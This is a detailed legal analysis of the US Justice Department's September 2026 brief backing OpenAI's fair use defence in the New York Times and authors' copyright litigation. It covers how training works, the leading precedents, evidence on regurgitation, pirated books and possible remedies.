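# The US Justice Department's fair use arguments for OpenAI in the New York Times copyright case (September 2026)

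## The lawsuit, the government's filing and the fair use test

On 1 September 2026 the US Department of Justice told a federal court in Manhattan that companies may train language models on copyrighted text without the owners' permission. It did so in a group of lawsuits that The New York Times, other publishers and many authors have brought against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest financial backer. The plaintiffs accuse the companies of copying their articles and books to build large language models (LLMs), the programs that generate ChatGPT's answers. The companies reply that the copying was fair use, a rule of US copyright law that permits some unlicensed uses of protected works. The government is not a party to the case, and the judge, Sidney Stein, may disregard its view. He had not ruled as of mid-November 2026.

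### Who sued whom

Authors sued OpenAI before the newspapers did. In July 2023 the comedian Sarah Silverman joined two lawsuits accusing Meta and OpenAI of having "ingested" her memoir, The New York Times reported. The Authors Guild, an advocacy organisation for writers, filed the first New York case on 20 September 2023. A group of nonfiction authors followed on 19 December and the Times on 27 December, according to the Authors Guild's *New York Times Sues OpenAI and Microsoft for Copyright Infringement*.

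Akin's *New York Times Accuses OpenAI and Microsoft of Copyright Infringement* (2023), a law firm's summary, identifies three main allegations in the Times's complaint: OpenAI and Microsoft trained the GPT models on unauthorised copies of Times articles, the finished models contain "memorized" copies of some articles, and the models reproduce Times material for users. According to Bloomberg Government's *New York Times Sues Microsoft, OpenAI for Copyright Breaches* (2023), the paper put its losses in the billions of dollars without naming a sum. It also wants a court order to stop the alleged infringement. OpenAI called the suit meritless from the start, and its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* accused the paper of "looking for an undeserved payday".

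By early 2025 twelve such suits were pending, four in northern California and eight in New York. OpenAI asked the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, a group of federal judges who can gather related cases before one court, to send them all to California. Most of the plaintiffs who responded opposed any merger. The panel merged the cases anyway, but in Manhattan, where Stein already had six of them. The panel explained in its *Transfer Order* (2025), dated 3 April, that every case would need the same evidence about how OpenAI and Microsoft trained their models.

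The plaintiffs' claims differed. The book authors objected mainly to the use of their works to train models. The newspapers objected to that and to the models' output, which they said included verbatim passages and detailed summaries of their stories. Raw Story and The Intercept sued under a different statute, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, over the removal of details such as author and title from their articles. One plaintiff wanted to represent YouTube creators whose video transcripts had gone into the training data. The panel thought the shared facts outweighed these differences. It merged the cases for pretrial work only, so a California suit that needed a trial would ordinarily return to California.

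The combined litigation has the docket number 25-md-3143, according to *Case Management Order No. 1* (Stein, 2025), signed on 30 April. Stein had already rejected the newspapers' "hot news" claims, a state-law complaint about free-riding on fresh reporting, in an opinion of 4 April (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025). He had also dismissed several of their Digital Millennium Copyright Act claims. He let the infringement claims of the Times, the Daily News and the Center for Investigative Reporting go forward, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Copyright Suit Consolidation Portends Consistency, Risk*. The digital publisher Ziff Davis later joined the litigation, according to *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* (Durkin Richer, 2026). These four and The Intercept are the news plaintiffs.

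### The statement of interest

A statement of interest is a brief that the government files in a lawsuit between other parties. The authority to file one comes from 28 U.S.C. § 517, which allows the Attorney General to send any Justice Department officer "to attend to the interests of the United States" in a pending suit. The department reads the statute as covering both state and federal courts.

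Matthew Sag, a law professor who has written on copyright and text mining for well over a decade, calls such a statement basically the government's version of an amicus brief, the "friend of the court" argument that outsiders submit. Unlike outsiders, the government doesn't need the judge's permission to file. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that Stein gave permission for 56 amicus briefs on 6 November. The government also faces no deadline, according to Revera's *US DOJ Backs OpenAI in Copyright Case*, a law firm's note. Neither kind of brief binds the judge.

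Revera lists three signers: Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward Jr., Assistant Attorney General Brett Shumate and Michael Weisbuch, a senior counsel. No career antitrust attorney signed, which Fischer and Flynn (2026), in *Scoop*, found unusual for this kind of filing. The filing appears to be the first in which the federal government has taken a position in any of the copyright cases over AI training, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026). Ten months earlier, an organisation backed by large technology companies had urged the department to step in, according to Schliep (2025), in *Tech-Backed Group Wants DOJ's Help In AI Copyright Cases*.

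The department filed on Tuesday 1 September, late in the evening according to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. The press picked it up the next day, which probably explains why NOTUS's *'Darn Unusual' DOJ Filing Has the Trump Administration on Different Path* gives the date as Wednesday. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* gives it as Thursday.

Stein received the government's brief three days before the parties' motions on fair use. On Friday 4 September, the Times, OpenAI and Microsoft all filed for summary judgment, a ruling without trial that a judge can give when the parties have no real dispute about the material facts. The Times argued that the companies had copied its work at scale to build commercial substitutes for it. OpenAI argued that existing law lets it train on publicly available text, that nobody owns reported facts, and that ChatGPT's answers do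 not replace the Times in the market. If Stein grants neither side a complete win, a trial could follow in 2027.

### What happens to one article

Copyright gives an author several separate rights, including the rights to copy and distribute a work. A company that builds a language model uses a text in several ways, and a court may judge each use separately. Following one article through the process, such as an 800-word Times report on a city council's budget vote, helps to distinguish these uses.

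To collect training text, a company uses a crawler, a program that visits web pages and saves a complete copy of each. How the company got the copy can matter legally. Waldvogel (2026) notes in *DOJ urges judge to rule for OpenAI, Microsoft in N.Y. Times lawsuit* that developers scrape vast amounts of text from the internet, but that OpenAI also pays some publishers, including the Associated Press, for permission to train on their stories. Other developers have taken books from pirate sites.

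Engineers strip out the menus and advertisements and save the text in a dataset with millions of other documents. The file can stay on the company's servers after training ends and can be used for the next model or another purpose.

**Turning the text into tokens.** Software cuts the article into tokens, which are short strings of characters, often whole words and sometimes parts of words. It replaces each token with a number from a fixed list, so our 800 words become about a thousand numbers. Anyone who has the list can turn the numbers back into the article, and the transfer panel accordingly wrote of "encoded copies" of the works. The numbers at this step are still the article in another notation, even though lawyers may describe training as converting text into numbers.

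**Training.** Here the article begins to affect the model itself. A model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters; the panel, relying on the parties, put the count for GPT-4 at about 1.76 trillion. The panel described a procedure in which the developer hides words from the model, has it predict them, and adjusts the parameters to shrink the gap between the prediction and the real word. In GPT models the hidden word is always the next one. Suppose the text so far reads "The council voted to" and the next token is "approve". The model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability, and perhaps it gives "approve" 0.20. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of that probability:

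error = −ln(0.20) ≈ 1.61

The training software calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would alter the error, then moves each one slightly in the direction that lowers it. If the model now gives "approve" a probability of 0.21, the error has dropped to about 1.56. The software repeats this for every token of the article and then for the rest of the dataset, which for a leading model runs to trillions of tokens. In testimony to a Senate committee, the law professor Edward Lee (2025) quoted a court's description of this process, in which the model learns "statistical patterns" of how words occur together.

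Training on the council story slightly adjusts the model's parameters, as does training on everything else in the dataset, but it doesn't store the story as a file. When a passage appears many times in the data, however, the adjustments can add up until the model can reproduce it, which is what the Times means by memorised copies. Developers often follow the main training with fine-tuning, which is further training on selected texts or human feedback, partly to discourage unwanted behaviour.

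**Producing output.** A user types a question and the model generates an answer token by token. Most answers will have nothing to do with the council. Some may state the result of the vote, which copyright does not protect because it is a fact. A few may repeat the reporter's wording closely or exactly, which lawyers and engineers call regurgitation. The Times alleges that ChatGPT has regurgitated its articles.

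Music Business Worldwide's *Donald Trump's administration just sided with OpenAI* reports that the Justice Department divided the process into broader stages of acquiring material, training on it and generating output, and defended only the training. Tokens seem to belong to the training stage, since the department described it as copying works to feed them to the model. The stored dataset is harder to place. IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* (2026) lists the acquisition and storage of training data among the questions the government left open, but Sag reads the department as treating the copies made to assemble a dataset as part of training. The difference could matter a good deal to a company that scraped an article once and has kept it ever since.

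### The four factors

Congress wrote fair use into § 107 of the Copyright Act. The section lists typical purposes, such as criticism, news reporting, teaching and research, and sets out four factors for courts to consider.

1. *The purpose and character of the use.* What did the copier want the work for, and was the use commercial? A use with a further purpose or a different character from the original's is "transformative", and this counts in its favour. A parody of a song is the familiar example.
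2. *The nature of the copyrighted work.* Copyright protects a novel more strongly than a report of facts, and courts give authors more protection before publication than after it.
3. *The amount of the work that the copier took.* Courts look at quality as well as quantity, so a short extract can weigh heavily if it is the heart of the work.
4. *The effect on the market for the work, or on its value.* If people will take the copy instead of the original, the use is hard to defend. Courts also ask about markets the author could reasonably be expected to enter, such as translations or licences.

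Courts weigh the four factors together in light of copyright's purpose, without a fixed formula, so a party can lose on one factor and still win the case. For example, a search engine that copies whole web pages does badly on the amount copied but may do well on purpose and market effect. Those two factors are related, because a use with a really different purpose is less likely to take the original's customers.

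The department quoted the statute's description of fair use as "not an infringement". Techdirt's *The DOJ's AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct* (2026) emphasized this point, arguing that people too often treat fair use as an excuse for a wrong already done. The phrase has limited effect in court, because the party that copied, here OpenAI and Microsoft, still has to prove that its use was fair.

Before the government wrote to Stein, two federal judges in California had applied the fair use test to language models trained on books. Both ruled in June 2025, and neither decision binds a judge in New York. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that its downloading of books from pirate libraries was not. Anthropic settled with the authors over the pirated copies for $1.5 billion that September. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms*, Judge Vince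 Chhabria granted Meta summary judgment on training, though he suggested that other authors with better evidence of market harm might win.

### The government's case in outline

The department asked Stein to decide only whether copying works to train a model is fair use, and argued that it generally is. Its lawyers wrote that the United States has a strong interest in the court "rejecting any argument that ...". They focused on the Times's claims but said the reasoning also covers the related suits by book authors and publishers. They did not suggest that OpenAI had acted on the government's behalf, an argument that would have brought in a separate statute on government use of copyrighted works.

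This position is somewhat strained. The department's lawyers conceded that fair use "hinges on the specific facts and uses at issue in each case", a line highlighted in Albanese's *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (2026). Yet Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* is surely right that they want a practical rule, under which training on copyrighted text is not infringement unless some separate use also replaces the protected expression.

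The arguments come roughly in this order:

1. **The country needs a strong AI industry.** The first four pages are about national security, scientific progress and prosperity. A ruling against fair use would help foreign rivals, and licence fees would leave model-building to the few companies that can afford them.
2. **Training is "exceedingly transformative".** The Times publishes an article to inform readers. OpenAI copies it to extract patterns in language and build a tool that can edit, translate or write something new. The department relied on *Google v. Oracle* (2021), in which the Supreme Court excused Google's copying of software code for a new smartphone platform, and said that OpenAI's commercial motive should count for little.
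3. **Training does not replace the article.** A training copy shows the public nothing, so nobody can read it instead of the Times.
4. **Competition alone is not harm.** An output that copies none of an article's protected expression is not a substitute for it, even if the two compete for readers. The department therefore rejected "market dilution", the theory that a flood of new works can harm the market for the old ones without copying them, and called Chhabria's use of it "deeply flawed".
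5. **The public benefits count too.** Models help writers, researchers and small publishers, and the department wanted the court to set those gains against any loss under the fourth factor.
6. **Congress should make any new rule.** If the technology calls for different copyright principles, that is a policy choice for legislators.

The department addressed the second and third factors only in a footnote, according to *The DOJ Chimes In on Fair Use and AI*, a commentary by the law firm Sterne Kessler. It said both favour fair use because training does not make the copied works available to the public. It also asked that any remedy go no further than the plaintiffs need, so that a few bad outputs would not justify restricting training in general.

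That footnote gives the same reason as the third argument, that an article absorbed into a model's parameters reaches no reader. The reason holds only if a court considers training by itself. Users do see ChatGPT's answers, and the department accepted that an output that reconstructs an article may not be transformative. If Stein treated the training and the answers as one continuous use, the reason would fail for any article that ChatGPT repeats, and the government would have to defend the commercial product as a whole.

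## Whether training and output are separate uses

The department relies on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), a Supreme Court case about a magazine cover, to argue that training should be judged separately from ChatGPT's answers.

### *Warhol* and the specific use

In 1981 the photographer Lynn Goldsmith took a portrait of the musician Prince. Three years later *Vanity Fair* paid her $400 for the right to base one illustration on it. Andy Warhol made the illustration, then made fifteen more portraits from the photograph without her permission. After Prince died in 2016, Condé Nast, the magazine's parent company, paid the Andy Warhol Foundation $10,000 to put one of the fifteen, *Orange Prince*, on the cover of a commemorative issue, and Goldsmith received nothing.

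Goldsmith won by seven votes to two. The justices had only the first fair use factor before them, and they applied it only to the foundation's licence to Condé Nast. Goldsmith sold pictures of Prince to magazines for stories about Prince, and the foundation had done the same with a picture made from one of her photographs. The majority found the two purposes too similar and said the foundation had no separate justification for copying this particular photograph. It left open whether Warhol had infringed anything by making the portraits, writing that the same copying "may be fair when used for one purpose but not another". Justice Neil Gorsuch added in a concurrence that showing the picture in a nonprofit museum might well be fair.

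The department argues that a court has to assess the specific use that the plaintiff complains of. It treats copying an article to train a model as one use and sending text to a user, perhaps years later, as another. On this view, an infringing answer is not a reason to find the training unlawful too. Sterne Kessler read the filing to mean that the department considers possible infringing outputs irrelevant to the question about training. According to IPWatchdog, the department conceded that a model that reconstructs a work and distributes it could raise different issues.

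In *Warhol*, the rule helped the copyright owner, because the foundation couldn't use the artistic merit of the canvases to justify the licence. The department applied the same rule in the copier's favour. That seems legitimate, because judging each use separately should also mean that one unfair use doesn't automatically make another unfair.

But *Warhol* doesn't settle whether a later use can be evidence of an earlier one's purpose. Nobody reads a training copy, so its purpose lies in what the company plans to do with the finished model. The department relied on this when it praised training, in a passage Sag quotes, for producing tools that can "edit an email" or translate an excerpt. Edited emails and translations are outputs, and if useful outputs help to prove that training is transformative, infringing ones must be able to count against it, at least when they are common. The department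 could reasonably reply that it meant the model's general abilities, which a few infringing outputs don't change, but that reply depends on how many there are.

### A model trained only on Harry Potter

Sag agrees with most of what the department told Stein but called this part "a little bit too categorical". He imagines training a language model only on the Harry Potter novels, then releasing a product that reliably writes new Harry Potter stories, closely reproducing J.K. Rowling's characters, settings, plots and expression.

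The training can't be fair use here, because the stories were the only reason for making the copies. Under the department's reasoning it might still be fair, since the software learned statistical patterns from the novels, no reader saw the training copies, and Rowling could sue over the stories separately. The department is right that training the model and generating a story with it are different acts, but it is wrong to assume that one can't be evidence about the other.

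Sag would analyze training and output separately but let a developer's handling of outputs affect the judgment on training. If a model in ordinary use produced infringing text in very large volumes, he doesn't think any theory of transformative use could justify the training. He doubts that OpenAI would mind conceding this, because a model that reliably reproduced its training data would be "a catastrophically expensive photocopier", and companies train on enormous, varied collections to get a general tool.

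Sag (2026) has since put a similar view before the court in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, dated 29 October and supporting neither party. He told Stein that whether a use is transformative is measured by outputs "under realistic conditions". This gives outputs a larger role than his September post did, but only those produced under realistic conditions. In September he had already dismissed passages extracted from ChatGPT under abnormal conditions as poor evidence against training.

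OpenAI's briefs fit Sag's position better than the department's. Its lawyers filed two on 4 September, OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) in response to the news plaintiffs and OpenAI (2026) in response to the book authors. In a footnote to each, they wrote that a claim over any particular output would need its own analysis. But in the main text they argued at length that ChatGPT almost never repeats its training texts. They used this to defend the training under the first, third and fourth factors, which implies that outputs are relevant to whether training is fair use.

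They probably had *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015) in mind, usually called *Google Books*. The Second Circuit, the appeals court whose decisions bind Stein, approved Google's scanning of whole books for a search tool. Because the court looked closely at how much text the tool let the public see, Stein would have trouble ignoring outputs.

### How often ChatGPT repeats its training texts

Some experts in the case searched real conversations for passages from the plaintiffs' works, and others tried to force the models to reproduce passages. All the figures below, including those for the plaintiffs' experts, come from OpenAI's two briefs. Much of what the plaintiffs wrote on the subject is redacted.

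| Experts | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, on news | Search of 20 million ChatGPT conversations | 24 verbatim passages |
| OpenAI's, on news | Prompts about 710 random articles, over 68,000 answers | No regurgitation |
| OpenAI's, on news | Over 9,400 adversarial prompts aimed at 19 articles | 2.3% of the text on average |
| The Times's, Daily News's and Ziff Davis's | Over 250 million prompts, some to non-public models | Parts of under 2.6% of the works; on average under 4.4% of each |
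| OpenAI's, on books | Search of 20 million ChatGPT conversations | 14 verbatim or near-verbatim passages |
| The authors', on books | Search of 108 million ChatGPT conversations | 31 passages |
| The authors', on books | Over 5.3 million prompts, mostly passages to continue | Success in 0.53% of attempts; longest passage 1,899 words |

Real conversations contained very little copying. The plaintiffs' experts put the rate for news between 0.000002% (The Intercept) and 0.00011% (the Times and the Daily News), below the 0.00012% that OpenAI's expert found. The longest verbatim news passages were 29 and 43 words, and 43 words is about a twentieth of our 800-word council story. At a rate of 0.00012%, a billion conversations would still contain about 1,200 copied passages, but this is far less copying than with the Harry Potter model.

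One possible objection is that the rate OpenAI's expert reported reflects OpenAI's blocking of regurgitated text. In March 2026 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million output logs from before the blocking began, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Those logs and the 20 million conversations total 108 million, the size of the sample in which the authors' expert found 31 passages. That search therefore probably covered the older logs too, and it found a lower rate than OpenAI's expert had reported for books, although the methods differed.

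The forced tests are better evidence of what the models memorised. OpenAI's percentages may make the amounts look smaller than they are. The Times alone asserts 6.03 million articles, according to PPC Land, a trade news site, and 2.6% of those would be about 157,000. That is an upper limit, because OpenAI wrote "less than 2.6%" and pooled three groups of plaintiffs, but the models may still hold fragments of a great many articles. The 1,899-word book passage is 0.6% of George R.R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*. OpenAI's lawyers compare these results with *Google Books*, where the plaintiffs' experts pieced together 16% of a book from search snippets and Google still won.

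OpenAI attributes memorisation mainly to repetition, and it admits that nothing in pretraining, the main training stage, lets a model distinguish a much-quoted copyrighted passage from a common idiom. Its engineers therefore remove duplicates and avoid reusing an excerpt until the model has trained on the rest of the dataset. They then train the model to refuse requests for copyrighted text. Finally, they screen answers with a Bloom filter, a compact index for quickly checking whether a phrase is probably in a stored set. The index holds only a subset of the training text, chosen from sequences that proved easier to extract in internal tests.

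The refusals and the filter come after pretraining, so the low rate in real conversations is better evidence about the product than about the training. If Stein accepted the department's strict separation of training and output, OpenAI's best numbers would have little bearing on whether the training was fair. They matter much more under Sag's approach.

The Times's best-known examples come from Exhibit J to its complaint, a collection of ChatGPT outputs that copy its articles. OpenAI says the Times manipulated prompts to "manufacture forced regurgitation". In March, OpenAI asked Wang for the prompts behind the exhibit and for permission to question the consultant who worked on it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit*, 2026). If users would never write such prompts, the exhibit is poor evidence of what they receive, though still good evidence of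 memorisation.

These counts don't settle how to treat close paraphrase. The news figures cover only verbatim passages, but the Times also complains of answers that closely summarise its stories. OpenAI replies that Stein already held in April 2025 that works that share only facts and ideas aren't substantially similar. That holding should protect many summaries of news, but it may give less protection to summaries of novels, because their plots and characters are invented.

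### One commercial project

The plaintiffs also divide the companies' conduct into separate acts. The news plaintiffs want a finding of liability at each phase, according to *AI's promise does not justify using any means to build it* (Kint, 2026), a commentary by the head of a publishers' trade association. The phases are data acquisition, training, "grounding" (fetching web pages to answer a question), output, and what appears to be an exchange of copies between OpenAI and Microsoft. The book authors pleaded outputs as a "separate, independent basis" for infringement, and OpenAI asked the court to dismiss that claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks to Toss Claims it Says Broadened Merged AI Suits* (2025).

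Nobody disputes that there were several acts. The plaintiffs argue that the companies copied their work to sell a product that competes with it, and that a court can't describe the purpose of the copying without looking at the product.

The book authors give the fullest version of this argument in the Authors Guild's *Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law* (2026). They argue that OpenAI sought out books because it wanted models that write like authors. They cite an internal presentation's statement that the training objective made the "models want to regurgitate" their training text. They also cite Tarun Gogineni, whom OpenAI hired in 2022 to improve its models' writing. In 2025 he tweeted that his "research mission" was to get GPT models to finish *A Song of Ice and Fire*. The fantasy series, by George R.R. Martin, one of the plaintiffs, still lacks its final two volumes.

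The ambition in Gogineni's tweets is very close to Sag's Harry Potter example, but the tweets are weaker as evidence of why OpenAI trained the models in this case. GPT-3 came out two years before Gogineni joined the company, and the newest of the disputed models dates from 2024, a year before the tweets. One employee's tweets also don't establish a company's purpose. But the authors can cite a footnote in *Kadrey*, in which Chhabria wrote that the first factor would favour plaintiffs if a developer had designed its model to create works that compete with the training texts, though he saw no sign that Meta had done so.

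The news plaintiffs quote Microsoft's lead counsel as saying that chatbots, unlike a list of links, are "actually designed to answer your question", according to MLex's *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case* (2026). A reader who gets an answer has less reason to visit the newspaper. Axios reported that the Times says this distinguishes its case from *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, where it says the plaintiffs didn't show that outputs competed with their work. The records give this some support. The *Bartz* plaintiffs didn't allege that Anthropic's chatbot gave users infringing copies, and the experts in *Kadrey* could extract no more than 50 words from a plaintiff's book. Neither judge had to decide whether widespread infringing output would undermine the fair use case for training. Chhabria and the department disagree on the separate question of whether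 an answer that copies nothing can count as harm.

Stein may have to rule on OpenAI's training before he hears the whole case about its outputs. PPC Land reports that the news plaintiffs are pressing their output and grounding claims only against Microsoft for now, because they consider those claims against OpenAI premature until the court resolves a sanctions motion. In July they accused OpenAI of withholding evidence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026). This order does no harm if the department is right that outputs don't matter to the ruling on training, but if Sag is right, Stein could be making that ruling without some of the relevant evidence.

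### Pirated books and a restricted archive

The department left open whether training on pirated copies can be fair use. Its argument that each use should be judged separately is awkward for OpenAI here, because the book authors argue the same thing. They say that under *Warhol*, downloading a book from a pirate site is a separate use, whatever the company does with the file afterwards. OpenAI trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 partly on books from Library Genesis (LibGen), a pirate library.

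The authors rely heavily on *Bartz*. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites and kept them as a permanent library, including books it might never train on. Alsup judged this library separately from the training and called it "its own use—and not a transformative one". In another passage, he described such piracy as "inherently, irredeemably infringing" even if a company uses the copies immediately for training and then discards them.

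Much of this reasoning may not be binding, even in California. In a brief for another case, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress (2026), a digital rights group and a technology industry coalition, pointed out that Alsup expressly declined to decide *Bartz* on the broader rule. His holding is easier to apply to a company that stockpiles pirated books than to one that downloads them only for training.

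OpenAI says it belongs in the latter group. Its lawyers want Stein to treat downloading and training as one "course of conduct" with one transformative purpose, as Chhabria did for Meta. They add that the plaintiffs in *Google Books* attacked the scanning by itself, as mere "mechanical conversion", and lost. The authors reply that OpenAI used the books for several other purposes, which are redacted, and that it deleted its LibGen files in 2022 over legal concerns. They also have a Second Circuit precedent in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), where the court held that doing research did not by itself excuse an oil company's photocopying of journal articles for its scientists' files.

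Both sides apply *Warhol* selectively. OpenAI treats downloading and training as one use and the chatbot's answers as another, while the authors separate downloading from training but group training with the answers. OpenAI could reasonably argue that a download made only for training has no purpose of its own, whereas a chatbot's answer depends on a user's question and usually has nothing to do with any plaintiff's work. But that argument requires OpenAI to have wanted the books only for training, which the authors dispute. In his October brief, Sag treats acquisition from "unsavory sources" as a fourth-factor issue rather than a separate use.

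The news cases also raise a problem with how OpenAI acquired material. OpenAI obtained the New York Times Annotated Corpus, a research collection of more than 1.8 million articles from 1987 to 2007, from the Linguistic Data Consortium, PPC Land reports. The licence allowed only non-commercial linguistic education, research and technology development. A ruling that training is generally fair wouldn't by itself settle whether OpenAI complied with those terms.

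### Limiting the remedy

The department wanted any future remedy to be "limited to what is necessary to afford plaintiffs complete relief", which Lowenstein Sandler describes as a call for remedies that focus on output. Under that approach, Stein might, for example, order OpenAI to improve its filter, but not to delete a model or buy licences for everything in the dataset.

The difference in damages could be billions of dollars. For works registered in time, the Copyright Act allows statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The news plaintiffs want Stein to count each article as a work, and their experts contend that OpenAI trained on 6.3 million of them. If every article qualified, the minimum would be about $4.7 billion. PPC Land reports that the experts' opening reports identified 68 alleged regurgitations in 108 million conversations.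 Even at $150,000 each, those would come to about $10 million, though a search of every ChatGPT conversation would surely find more.

The department's position is sensible advice on how to remedy infringing answers, since courts ordinarily fit an order to the violation, but it doesn't help decide whether training itself infringes. If Stein ruled that it does, complete relief would have to cover the training too. He could still decline to stop the training, because the Second Circuit held in *Salinger v. Colting* (2010) that copyright owners have no automatic right to an injunction. OpenAI would then owe damages for the articles it had copied.

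## Whether training is a transformative use

The department argues that OpenAI copies articles for a purpose so unlike a newspaper's that the first fair use factor clearly favours training. According to Sterne Kessler, the department's lawyers started from the view that copyright exists to promote scientific and artistic progress, not to reward authors' labour. They argue that courts should therefore leave later users "fair breathing room". The filing emphasises the first factor more than market effect.

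### The argument step by step

The central passage of the filing, which Sag quotes at length, contains three premises and a conclusion:

1. Publishers and authors use language "to directly entertain or educate a reading audience".
2. OpenAI copies their texts so that a model can learn "statistical patterns in written text, including vocabulary, syntax, and knowledge".
3. Building "an intelligent, interactive model" differs in kind from entertaining or educating readers.
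4. Training is therefore transformative, "spectacularly so".

In *Bartz*, Alsup called Anthropic's training "exceedingly transformative", and Revera attributes "spectacularly so" to him as well. The department also quotes "highly transformative", which is Chhabria's phrase from *Kadrey*.

Few people would dispute this description of publishing, and the description of training is also accurate. The word "knowledge" is more problematic because knowledge, unlike vocabulary and syntax, is a large part of what a newspaper sells. If several articles in the dataset report a city council's vote, the model may later be able to tell a user the result.

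Taking knowledge from an article isn't infringement in itself, because copyright doesn't protect facts. Sag's October brief cites *Hoehling v. Universal City Studios* (1980), in which the Second Circuit let a film studio use a writer's theory about who destroyed the airship *Hindenburg*. But a model that has learned a lot about the world can do some of what a newspaper does, which makes it harder to say that their purposes differ in kind.

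Whether training is transformative depends largely on how one describes its purpose. OpenAI copied the council story both to adjust numbers in a model and to build a product that answers questions. In *Warhol*, the foundation described its picture as a comment on celebrity but lost because the picture served the same purpose in a magazine as Goldsmith's photograph. Stein could similarly consider what people use ChatGPT for. That wouldn't necessarily hurt OpenAI, since many of those uses, such as drafting emails or fixing code, have little in common with reading a newspaper.

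### *Bartz* and *Kadrey* on purpose

Alsup relied on a comparison with human learning. He wrote that Anthropic's models trained on books like "any reader aspiring to be a writer", to create something different. People have always read books, remembered them and drawn on them in their own writing, and he thought that making them pay each time would be "unthinkable".

Chhabria instead compared the purposes for which the books were used. People read the plaintiffs' books for entertainment or education, while Meta used them to make a tool that can translate a passage or write a skit. He thought the comparison with a human learner was misleading, because one person with a language model can produce far more text than one person who has learned to write. The reasoning in the department's passage comes mostly from Chhabria, and the tone comes from Alsup.

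These two rulings support the department more directly than anything else it cites, because they concern the same technology and the same kind of copying. But both judges treated purpose as only one part of the test. Alsup also distinguished between Anthropic's copies. He approved of the company buying printed books, scanning them and destroying the paper, but for the narrower reason that each scan replaced a copy the company already owned.

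The Times disputes that OpenAI's training was transformative. It also wants Stein to apply Supreme Court and Second Circuit precedents instead of two recent trial court rulings from California, Axios reported. Only the higher courts' precedents bind him, but neither court has ruled on training a language model. Stein will therefore have to reason from cases about other technologies, whichever side he favours.

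### *Google v. Oracle*

The department's main Supreme Court precedent on transformation is Google v. Oracle, a software case. Google copied about 11,500 lines of Java's "declaring code", the labels programmers use to call up ready-made routines, so that programmers who knew the Java language could write applications for Android phones. It wrote its own code to carry the routines out. Oracle, which had acquired the company that created Java, sued. In 2021 the Court ruled for Google by six votes to two, assuming for the sake of argument that copyright protected the labels.

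The justices accepted that Google had copied the labels partly to let programmers call up routines, which was why Java's makers had written them. They still found the use transformative because Google had put the labels into a new environment, the smartphone, and had taken only what programmers needed to apply their existing skills.

The department extends this reasoning to training. If copying code exactly was transformative because it let programmers use their skills in a new system, then copying a text to teach a model how data relate is "at least as transformative", in Revera's paraphrase. Sterne Kessler reports that the department goes further and claims training is the stronger case. The department probably reasons that the labels Google copied went into the finished product and served their original function there, while nobody reads an article during training.

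This argument is good if transformation means distance from the original function, but weaker if *Oracle* depended on the kind of work Google copied. The majority stressed that declaring code is functional and further from the core of copyright than most computer programs. It also reasoned that Google needed to copy the code because programmers who had learned one set of labels couldn't use their skills with another. Two years later, in *Warhol*, the Court explained *Oracle* partly by this need.

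OpenAI didn't need the council story in the same way, because a model would learn English syntax without it. The department could reply that a model needs an enormous and varied collection of text, even if it doesn't need any particular item. That is true, but it supports copying text in general better than it supports copying these plaintiffs' text.

### Book search and non-expressive use

*Google Books* is probably more important to Stein than *Oracle*, since it binds him and concerns ordinary prose. Google scanned more than 20 million books, mostly from university libraries, without asking the authors, and let the public search them. A user who enters a phrase learns which books contain it and how often, and for many books sees a few snippets, each about an eighth of a page. Another tool shows how often a word has appeared in print over the centuries.

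In *Google Books* (2015), the Second Circuit held that copying whole books to build a search tool was transformative because the tool gave people information *about* the books. Judge Pierre Leval wrote the opinion. He had proposed the idea of transformative use in a 1990 article, and the Supreme Court later adopted it. In *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), the same court had approved a library consortium's search tool that showed only which pages contained a search term and how often it appeared.

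This supports the department's account of training fairly well. Word frequencies are statistics about texts, and a model's parameters are also derived from how words occur together. Sag has argued since 2009 that these cases share a principle, which he calls non-expressive use. On this view, copying that doesn't communicate the author's original expression to a new audience doesn't replace the original, and is fair unless it significantly harms the market in some other way. He also applies the principle to plagiarism detectors and reverse engineering. The department follows the same reasoning without using his term.

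ChatGPT is still very different from book search. Leval himself wrote that *Google Books* "tests the boundaries of fair use". Google showed users the statistics themselves, which often led them to the book, whereas OpenAI's model uses what it has learned to write new text that a person may read instead of the book.

The Second Circuit has also held that a useful search tool does not make everything a company attaches to it fair use. In *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018), a company recorded television broadcasts, made them searchable and let its clients watch clips of up to ten minutes. The judges found the service somewhat transformative because it helped clients find what they wanted, but they ruled against it since the clips gave clients nearly everything they might want from Fox's programmes. ChatGPT rarely reproduces anything comparable from its training texts, so *TVEyes* is a stronger precedent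 against particular outputs than against training.

### OpenAI's commercial motive

The first factor includes whether a use is commercial, and OpenAI sells access to its models. The department said this should count for little. The usual rule comes from *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), a case about a rap group's parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman", in which the Supreme Court said that the more transformative a use is, the less its commercial character matters. Google sought profit in both *Oracle* and *Google Books*, and it won both cases. Sag's October brief goes further, calling the commercial nature of highly transformative uses "essentially irrelevant in these cases".

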